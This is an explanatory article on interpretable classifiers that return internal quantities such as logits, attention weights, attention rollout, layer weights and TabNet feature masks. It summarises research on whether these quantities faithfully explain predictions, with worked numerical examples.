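# Interpretable classifiers that output internal quantities with their predictions

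## What a classifier can return besides a label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to a species of bird. The class it picks is called the label. Most modern classifiers learn from past cases that people have labeled. A training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program, called weights, until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. The program computes many other numbers on the way to a label, and its developers can choose to return some of them with the prediction. The returned numbers are called exposed quantities. Developers usually expose them to let people see what the prediction depended on.

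### From input to label

A neural network, the usual kind of classifier for images and text, computes its prediction through a series of layers. *LAYA* (Vessio, 2025) describes the standard arrangement. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The first layer turns x into a new list h₁, the second turns h₁ into h₂, and so on up to the last hidden layer, which produces h_L. Each number in h₁ through h_L is the activation of one unit of the network for that input. The output head then multiplies h_L by a table of weights W and adds a constant b, called the bias, to give one raw score, or logit, per class. A final function converts the logits into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

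The logistic classifier is the smallest useful case. It has no hidden layers, so the input features go straight to the output head, and with two classes a single logit is enough. Suppose a lender uses one with two features, the applicant's years in the present job and the number of missed payments. The weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. For an applicant with one year in the job and two missed payments, the input is (1, 2), and

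logit = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + 0.5 = 0.5

probability of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

Since 0.62 is above one half, the label is "will repay". The two products, 2 and −2, are the two features' contributions to the logit, which equals their sum plus the bias.

### What a user learns from each number

Three applicants to this lender all get the same label.

| Applicant | Input | Contributions | Logit | Probability | Label |
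|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2, −2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | will repay |
| B | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | will repay |
| C | (3, 1) | 6, −1 | 5.5 | 0.996 | will repay |

Someone who sees only the label cannot tell these people apart. The probability separates C, a near-certain case, from A and B, who are close to the cutoff. In *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, Molnar (2025) counts this as a big advantage over a bare label, since 99% and 51% call for different treatment. Molnar adds that someone has to check that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the cases scored at 60% belong to the class. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it carries the same information as the probability. For a probability of 0.62, the logit is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5.

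Only the contributions distinguish A from B. The lender has no evidence in either direction for B, while A has a fair amount of evidence on both sides that happens to cancel. The logit equals the bias in both cases, and a loan officer might reasonably want to know that these two people get a favourable label because of a constant that has nothing to do with them.

The weights apply to every possible applicant. One more missed payment lowers the logit by 1, which multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(−1), or about 0.37. For A, this lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 and flips the label. For C, it lowers the probability only from 0.996 to 0.989. Anyone with the weights and the bias can work this out without asking the lender, because those three numbers are the entire model. A deep network has millions of weights, and a reader would learn very little from a list of them, so developers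 of such networks look for something to return between the label alone and the full list of weights.

### The choices a designer makes

The most basic choice is which quantity to return. Transformers, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face, leaves it to the programmer. According to *Model outputs*, a page of the library's documentation, a text classifier returns its logits by default. On request it also returns the activations at every layer and the attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that set how much each word enters a weighted average. The page's example feeds the sentence "Hello, my dog is cute" to BERT, a language model from Google. In the base version of BERT, with 12 layers of 768 units, that sentence yields two logits, 9,216 attention weights and 79,872 activations, which is too many for a person to read. The page also warns that in some models the last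 list of activations the programmer gets differs from the one the output head receives, because the model rescales it in between.

A classifier may or may not use a returned quantity to compute its prediction. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort designs by this property, calling an interpretable part intrinsic if changing it directly changes the output. Vessio's LAYA meets this test because its output head gives each layer a weight and uses the weights to compute the prediction. It maps the layers' activations to a common size, adds them up in proportion to the weights, which sum to one, and predicts from the sum. The sentences returned by Barratt's *InterpNET* (2017) do not meet the test. Barratt trained a bird classifier, then trained a second network to turn the classifier's concatenated activations into an English sentence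 about the bird. Deleting the second network would not change any label. Barratt also kept the second network's training from altering the classifier, to protect the classifier's accuracy.

XGBoost, a popular library for classifiers made of many decision trees, adds up a score from each tree. Its documentation page, *Prediction*, describes an option that returns the leaf each record reached in each tree, and those leaves determine the score. Another option returns a contribution for every feature. These contributions also sum to the score, but a separate algorithm computes them from the finished trees, and XGBoost doesn't use them to make the prediction.

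Designers also decide how much to condense the internal quantities a classifier returns. BERT returns the raw activations of each layer, while LAYA returns one weight per layer. Other designs sum masks over successive steps of computation or combine all the layers into a single matrix. Condensing makes a quantity easier to read but loses information. In LAYA, a layer's contribution to a logit is its weight multiplied by the output head's value for that layer's activations. Vessio treats the weight alone as the layer's contribution to the prediction, but the product can be close to zero or negative even when the weight is large.

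The lender already had a name for "missed payments", but an activation has no name. If inputs 1 and 2 had been the activations of units 17 and 212 in some network, the arithmetic would be identical, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a description for human readers. The description consists of a short name, a one-sentence explanation and some characteristic words. The mathematics does not guarantee that the description matches the variable.

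Finally, it matters who receives the number. In *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object that the usual term "black box" hides differences in how much a service reveals. A service can keep its weights secret and still return so much with each answer that an outsider learns nearly as much as from the weights. They ask designers to name three parties: the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record it concerns, and the adversary. At the lender, the caller may be a loan officer and the data subject an applicant, while the adversary could be a rival firm that poses as a customer or a thief who obtains someone else's report.

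### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often measured plausibility and reported it as faithfulness. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model's computation. The judge would probably be better off with no explanation.

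Barratt's bird sentences scored 37.9 on METEOR, which measures how closely a sentence matches reference sentences, against 29.2 for the best earlier system. But people wrote the reference sentences, so a high score means that the output resembles what a person would write about that bird. Barratt took the results as substantial evidence that the activations contain the reasoning behind the classification, but one of the paper's own comparisons weakens that reading. A version that received only the final class probabilities, and no hidden activations, still scored 35.0, achieving about two thirds of the improvement over the earlier system.

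An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would perform better, although the highlights have no connection to how the system computes its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can test it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

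### Interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation

A model is interpretable by design if its explanation consists of the quantities it uses to compute its prediction. The logistic classifier is the standard example. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, often one that changes the inputs and measures how the outputs change.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known case for building interpretability into a model. Rudin argued that a second model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, it could replace it. Even where the two agree, they may rely on different features. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida,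 three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences, found by an algorithm called CORELS, did about as well. Rudin concluded that interpretable models often don't have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, but conceded that they can take more computation and expertise to build.

Later evidence supports this concession. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that methods that search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train. Their benchmark provides less evidence about the trade-off because it included only interpretable methods. They cite a narrower comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off.

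The boundary between the two approaches is less firm than the terms suggest. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, notes that subtracting each feature's average contribution from its contribution in a linear model gives Shapley values, which most people class as a post-hoc method. The subtraction can change a contribution's sign. If the lender's average applicant has two years in the job and one missed payment, the average contributions are 4 and −1, and Applicant A's figures change from 2 and −2 to −2 and −1. Both sets of figures are correct, but the first compares A with zero and the second compares A with the average applicant, so A's one year in the job counts in A's favor only in the first.

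Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it, and that designs described this way should be tested in the same way as post-hoc methods.

### Three questions for any exposed quantity

*Does the quantity drive the prediction?* Madsen and colleagues turn this into conditions one can check. The quantity must be part of the computation, it must predict within a stated tolerance how far changing it will move the logit, and the change must be of a kind the training covered. The lender's model does well on this test. Its weight of −1 implies that a third missed payment will lower A's logit by exactly 1, and it does, from 0.5 to −0.5. The model would also return a confident score for an applicant with minus seven missed payments, which is the sort of case the last condition rules out.

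A quantity can pass every causal test and still have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Changing the variable changes the output as predicted, but the name doesn't mention gender. Years in the present job might also stand in for age, and arithmetic on the weights would not reveal it. Madsen and colleagues also require the model to output any part of the logit that the named quantities don't account for. For applicant A, the features' contributions cancel, so the entire logit is this unnamed remainder, the bias.

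*What else can someone infer from it?* Applicant A knows the input was (1, 2). Dividing the contributions 2 and −2 by those values gives the weights 2 and −1, so a single answer that includes the contributions and the bias reveals the whole model. With probabilities alone, A would need three well-chosen applications. Someone who knows the weights and sees A's contributions can also recover the input, dividing −2 by −1 to learn that A has missed two payments. Attacks on larger models exploit both kinds of inference.

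## Attention weights in text classifiers

An attention layer gives each word of a text a weight, and the classifier computes its prediction from the weighted average. Developers often show these weights to users as a heat map, with darker colors for higher weights. Two 2019 papers disagreed about whether these heat maps explain the prediction. Both studied recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, but researchers still use the papers' arguments when they test today's language models.

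### How the weights enter the prediction

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's hidden state h. The attention layer scores every hidden state, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights α that sum to one. For a text of T tokens, the output head receives the average

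s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

and computes the logit from s. Take a sentiment classifier that reads the review "gorgeous film overall". Its output head multiplies s by (1, −0.5) and has no bias.

| Token | Hidden state | Attention weight | Token's own logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | (3, 1) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| film | (3, 1) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| overall | (0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

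The average is (2.4, 1), so the logit is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and the probability of a positive review is 0.87. The heat map marks "gorgeous", as most readers would expect.

"Gorgeous" and "film" have the same hidden state here. In practice, two words can have nearly the same hidden state because in most encoders a word's hidden state can include information from neighboring words. Swapping the two weights, so that "film" gets 0.7 and "gorgeous" gets 0.1, leaves the average at (2.4, 1) and the prediction unchanged, but the heat map now marks "film".

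Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the logit as a weighted average of the tokens' own logits, where a token's own logit is the score the classifier would give if that token held all the weight. Weight can therefore move between any two tokens with equal own logits without changing the prediction, even if their hidden states differ. Longer texts allow more alternative weightings. In a film review of 179 tokens, the 179 weights only have to sum to one and average to the same logit to preserve the prediction.

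The heat map also doesn't show the signs in the last column. "Overall" has twice the weight of "film" but lowers the logit. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

People still read the weights as explanations, understandably, because the model produces one for each token without extra computation and uses them to make its prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote Li and colleagues (2016), who said that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They add that one of them had presented attention in the same way.

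### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on seven binary classification tasks. The texts were single sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB) labeled by sentiment, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, world and business news (AG News), and hospital discharge summaries labeled for diabetes or for the type of anemia. They also tested question answering on CNN articles and on short artificial stories, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

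Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can carry information from the whole text. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that computes each hidden state only from its own token.

They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with attention held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives some of the average τ values. For tasks with two classes, these are the averages for the class coded 0.

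| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Most words in a long text are irrelevant, and their order in a ranking is mostly noise, which could lower every correlation. Jain and Wallace concede this, but the same noise would affect the simple model, whose correlations are much higher than those in the other two columns. In the LSTM, gradients and leave-one-out scores also agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the encoder mixes information from different words. The LSTM attends to hidden states that depend on the whole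 text, but the heat map shows the weights on single words. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they allow that attention may agree better with both on the few most important words.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether different attention weights change the prediction by keeping the hidden states fixed and shuffling the weights among the tokens 100 times. For many texts, the median change in the output was small, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

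Then they searched for the most different weights they could find. For each text they looked for new weights α̃ that

maximize JSD(α̃, α), subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

When there are two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference between the old and new predicted probabilities. Its limit, ε, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ. It runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that share no tokens, and swapping the weights of "gorgeous" and "film" gives 0.25. In practice, the search was for several alternative sets of weights at once, which also had to differ from one another.

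For many texts, the search found weights that were close to the maximum distance from the original ones. In one negative film review, the original weights marked the word "waste" and the new ones marked "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with both sets of weights.

Positive diabetes cases were the main exception. A few words in a discharge summary are almost enough to determine that diagnosis, and moving weight off them changed the prediction. The arithmetic above explains this, since moving weight off a few tokens changes the output when their logits are unlike all the others. Jain and Wallace treated such cases as exceptions and concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations, at least with recurrent encoders.

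### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and adjusted them separately for each text, so they never produced a model that would by itself attend to "was".

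Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false. They were not surprised that alternatives exist, since 179 weights feed into one number.

This argument works if a user wants one possible account of the prediction, such as a set of words that would support it. It is weaker if the user wants to know which words were responsible, because "waste" and "was" can't both have been the main reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for exclusivity makes sense under a strict definition of transparency, and they designed a fairer version of the test.

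They trained a new LSTM, the adversary, to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. Its training minimized

TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_original) − λ KL(α_new ‖ α_original)

where KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights and λ sets how strongly the training rewards that distance. The adversary has one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't tailor its weights to each one as Jain and Wallace's search did.

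As a diagnostic test, they also took a simple model that sees each token without its context, fixed its attention weights to those of another model, and trained the rest. If those weights mark words that matter for the task, the simple model should do well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The adversary in the table has λ = 0.001.

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
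|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary LSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

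An LSTM with equal attention weights shows whether a task needs attention. On AG News and the newsgroup posts, equal weights barely lowered the scores (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. There is no reason to expect attention weights to explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need them.

In the diagnostic, the simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the task. On SST and IMDB, the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Anemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to the few telltale words in positive cases.

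The IMDB column also contains the best evidence for the other side. The adversary classified reviews as well as the original LSTM, although its weights were almost as far from the original's as possible, with an average JSD of 0.615. But those weights were poor guides for the simple model. An LSTM can therefore classify film reviews accurately while its heat maps mark unhelpful words, and a user couldn't tell from its accuracy. The diagnostic shows that ordinary training usually doesn't produce such a model, but it doesn't show that the original LSTM relied on the words it weighted most, because the test runs on a different model.

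Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original LSTM from eight random starting points. The weights hardly changed on SST, but they varied widely between runs for patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to mean that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients were less remarkable than they seemed. The variation might also worry a doctor reading the heat map, since retraining the same model on the same records could highlight different words.

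Attention weights may serve as a plausible explanation of a classifier's prediction, but anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. A developer can also train a model so that its attention weights mislead an auditor.

### Making the weights matter more

Tutek and Šnajder examined individual tokens' logits in trained LSTMs and found why attention weights can change so easily with little effect on the prediction. In an example from SST, putting all the weight on any one of most tokens would have produced nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. The encoder had spread information about the sentiment across the tokens, so it mattered little which ones received the most weight.

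They addressed this by keeping each hidden state close to the word it stands for. One version, called tying, penalizes the distance between a token's hidden state and its input representation during training. With tying, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 43.3 points on IMDB, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary LSTM, and by 18.0 points on SST, compared with 5.0. Tying itself lowered F1 by about one point on each dataset.

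These figures also qualify the 2019 result, since a 13.4-point drop from shuffling is not negligible. But a model can be sensitive to its attention weights even if those weights are not faithful. Tutek and Šnajder define relevant words as those a human reader would pick, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call a standard of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder also describe their own method as far from foolproof.

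The problem was worse in a deeper model. When Tutek and Šnajder used three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary model's score on IMDB by only 1.4 points. They call these results preliminary, but transformers have many more layers, and each layer has its own attention weights.

### Attention rollout

In a transformer, every token attends to every other token available to it in every layer, usually through several parallel sets of weights called heads, so BERT returns 9,216 attention weights for one short sentence. The weights in the first layer refer to words, but by the last layer each position combines information from many words, so a large weight on the position of "film" may have little to do with "film".

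Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input words. It averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix W, in which row i lists the weights that token i gives to all tokens. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, through what engineers call a residual connection, so each token keeps some of its earlier content. Rollout represents this by averaging W with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the layers together:

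A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model has two layers, with these matrices after the averaging step:

| | Row for token 1 | Row for token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| A₂ | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Rollout, A₂A₁ | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.24, 0.76) |

Token 1 gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 of its final content from input token 1, counting both the direct path and the path through token 2. The second layer's raw weights for token 1 were 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on token 2, so someone who looked only at those would think token 2 dominated. Many classifiers predict from the final state of one special token, and the heat map shows that token's rollout row.

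Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the resulting ranking with attention. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. But it was 0.69 for the first layer's raw weights, so most of the improvement comes from measuring attention to the input words themselves. They also classified sentiment with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, where rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

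Rollout treats a layer as if it only mixed tokens in proportion to their attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists what rollout omits, including the value and output matrices that transform each token before and after the mixing, the normalization steps, and the feed-forward networks between attention layers. A token can have a weight of 0.9 and still add almost nothing if the value matrix shrinks it to near zero. Rollout also assumes a fixed, equal split between the attention output and the residual connection, though in a real layer either can be much larger than the other.

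In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, Zhang and von Delft (2025) built a transformer to classify simulated snapshots of electrons on a grid. They removed the normalization and feed-forward steps between its two attention layers, which barely reduced accuracy on their data. The output of the attention layers is then a sum of four terms: the original input, the input mixed by each layer alone, and the input mixed by both. If the value matrices were also identity matrices, this sum would equal the rollout, apart from a scaling factor. The trained value matrices are not identity matrices, so rollout is still an approximation even in this simplified network. B-cos networks, by contrast, can be summarised exactly by a single matrix.

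The rows of a rollout matrix can also become more alike as layers are added. Biccari and colleagues measure the difference between rows with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. In the example it is 0.7 for A₁, 0.4 for A₂ and 0.28 for their product. As the coefficient approaches zero, every token's row approaches the same set of weights. In transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They warn that this convergence is not evidence of learning, because multiplying matrices of this kind can produce it. Their rollout rankings also correlated only weakly with a standard attribution method across the full list of variables, and they decline to call rollout a faithful explanation.

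*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout for vision transformers, arguing that it is closer to the model's actual forward computation than gradient methods are, because the attention matrices govern how information travels from image patches to the token the classifier reads. This argument depends on the architecture, and the paper doesn't apply rollout to Swin, which computes attention within small windows and has no such token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points to relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through both attention and feed-forward layers and conserves the total at each step. Rollout isn't tied to the score in this way, because its rows sum to one whatever the logit is.

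### Tests on current language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that most of the earlier evidence came from encoder models doing classification. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that changing the attention weights without retraining creates a model that no training run would have produced. Several recent tests avoid this problem by changing the input text instead.

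Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran such a test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, deleted all but the 20% of tokens with the most weight, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attention-chosen tokens beat, so chance would give 50%.

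| Model and task | Win rate when deleting other words |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, film reviews | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1, short sentiment | 53.2% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 44.0% |

Attention's win rate fell below 50% in four of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the win rate for gradients did so more often. On short sentiment texts, attention beat gradients in all seven models. This record is better than one might expect from the 2019 debate, but it depends heavily on the test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with random words from other texts, instead of deleting them, attention's win rate on sentence pairs dropped from 86.4% to 42.6% for Llama 3.2 but stayed at about 77% for Qwen. The win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for GPT-2 on short sentiment texts.

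Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, an encoder like those in the earlier studies. Attention beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin on 33.2% of film reviews and on none of the examples in the other four datasets. For gradients, the figure on film reviews was 57.4%. In three of the language models, Basu and Chakraborty detected no correlation between a heat map's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important, so heat maps that looked right to a person were not detectably more likely to pass the test.

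Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, addressed a flaw in an earlier test of this kind, where a method could score well by keeping more words. They made every method keep the same expected number of words, and used the last layer's raw attention in a Llama and a Mistral model. When they kept the highly weighted words, attention scored 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other, close to the best methods, while random weights scored 0.427 and 0.365. When they removed those words, attention scored 0.768 and 0.507, and random weights scored 0.779 and 0.499. Attention therefore found words that help support the output, but removing them disturbed the output about as much as removing random ones. This would be expected if the models can reach the same answer in several ways, although Huang and Chan caution that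 their altered inputs may not resemble natural text.

### LAYA's weights over layers

Attention can also weight things other than words. TabNet's feature masks weight the columns of tabular data, and LAYA, Vessio's output head, weights the layers of a network. A small scoring network computes LAYA's weights from the activations of all layers. Vessio tested LAYA on images, so the results may not carry over to text.

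On photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), LAYA's accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 71.1% for a standard output head that uses only the last layer. On paintings sorted by style, LAYA reached 79.7% and the standard head 66.5%, but concatenating the layers gave 81.7%.

Vessio checked the weights by masking one layer at a time, recording how much the model's confidence fell, and correlating the ranking of those drops with the ranking of the weights.

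| Source of the layer ranking | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA's weights | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Fixed weights, the same for every image | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Best gradient method | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The strong results in the first two columns come from networks that exposed only three layers each, which can be ordered in only six ways. The paintings are a harder test because their network has twelve layers, and LAYA barely improved on fixed weights there. LAYA did better at picking the single most influential layer. Masking its top choice for a painting lowered confidence by 0.58 on average, slightly more than for any other method.

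Gradient methods ranked the layers better than LAYA's weights did on all three datasets, even though LAYA uses those weights to compute its predictions and the gradient methods run afterwards. This may be because a layer's weight can differ from its contribution to the logit, and Vessio tested only the weights.

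## TabNet's feature masks for tabular data

Most of the data that companies and hospitals classify comes in tables, with one row per record and one column per feature. Ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, have long been the usual choice. In 2019 two researchers at Google released TabNet, a neural network designed to match the trees' accuracy and show which columns it used for each record. It works in several steps and outputs a mask, or set of weights over the columns, for each step.

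### How TabNet reaches a prediction

Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, used between three and ten steps. At step i, the network computes a mask M[i], multiplies each column by its weight in the mask, and passes the result through several layers. Those layers produce a list of numbers d[i] that counts towards the prediction, and another list a[i] that helps to compute the next mask:

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] × h(a[i−1]))

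logits = W × (ReLU(d[1]) + ReLU(d[2]) + …)

Here h is a small trained layer that gives every column a score, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W is the output head's table of weights. Like softmax, sparsemax turns scores into weights, but it can give a column a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts the same constant from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the constant so that the weights sum to one.

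The term P discourages the network from using a column again. It starts at 1 for every column, and after step i it is

P[i] = (γ − M[1]) × … × (γ − M[i])

If γ is 1, TabNet multiplies a column's score by zero in every step after the column receives the full weight of 1. A larger γ allows columns to be reused more, and Arık and Pfister tried values up to 2.

Suppose the lender from the first section switches to a TabNet with two steps and adds a third column, the applicant's age. For one applicant, step 1 scores the columns (years in job, missed payments, age) at (0.9, 0.5, −0.2). Sparsemax subtracts 0.2 from each score, sets negative results to 0, and returns (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas softmax would have returned (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). With γ = 1.5, P is now (0.8, 1.2, 1.5). Step 2 scores the columns at (0.5, 0.5, 0.8). Multiplying these scores by P gives (0.4, 0.6, 1.2), and sparsemax returns (0,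 0.2, 0.8). Without P, years in job would have had a weight of 0.23 in this step.

### From step masks to one importance score

Several masks per record are awkward to read, so Arık and Pfister combine them. They weight each mask by the size of its step's output:

η[i] = sum of the numbers in ReLU(d[i])

importance of column j = (η[1] M_j[1] + η[2] M_j[2] + …) / (η[1] + η[2] + …)

For many records, this gives a matrix with one row per record and one column per feature. If the two steps output (1, 0) and (1, 2) after ReLU, the lender's applicant gets these figures:

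| | Years in job | Missed payments | Age | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of step 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask of step 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Aggregate importance | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.60 | |
| Plain average of the masks | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | |

According to R Project's *Interpretation metrics from a TabNet model*, the R version of TabNet returns both the aggregate mask and the separate masks. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025), which uses TabNet to classify genetic variants in prostate cancer, stores the separate masks for each case and sums them by feature and by clinical category. The choice of aggregation method matters because the weighted aggregate ranks missed payments above years in the job, while the plain average reverses the order.

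The aggregate doesn't account for the output head. If W is (1, −0.5), step 1 adds 1 to the logit and step 2 adds 1 − 1 = 0. Age still gets 60% of the importance, even though it enters only at step 2, which has no net effect on the logit. Like attention weights, the masks have no sign, so they can't show whether age helped or hurt the applicant.

A column can also affect the prediction without appearing in the aggregate. If every number in d[1] were negative, η[1] would be zero and years in the job would get no importance. But step 1 also uses that column to produce a[1], which determines which columns step 2 selects.

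The separate masks avoid the problems that come from adding them together, and they affect the prediction because they multiply the inputs. But a mask shows only which columns entered a step. Arık and Pfister note that a mask value would equal the column's importance if the step's processing were linear, which it isn't. A step that receives age and missed payments might add them, compare them or give one of them little weight, and the mask would look the same.

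### The original evidence

Arık and Pfister tested the masks on synthetic tables with eleven columns, where they knew which columns determined the label. In Syn2, only columns 3 to 6 matter. In Syn4, column 11 determines whether the label depends on columns 1 and 2 or on columns 3 to 6. The aggregate masks were almost zero for irrelevant columns in both tables, and on Syn4 TabNet devoted a mask to column 11. However, Arık and Pfister trained the models for the published mask images on 10 million rows, instead of the 10,000 used in the accuracy tests, because the larger number gave sharper masks. In *Interpretation tools*, a tutorial for the R version of TabNet, a model trained on Syn2 data ranked the irrelevant column 10 above the relevant column 5.

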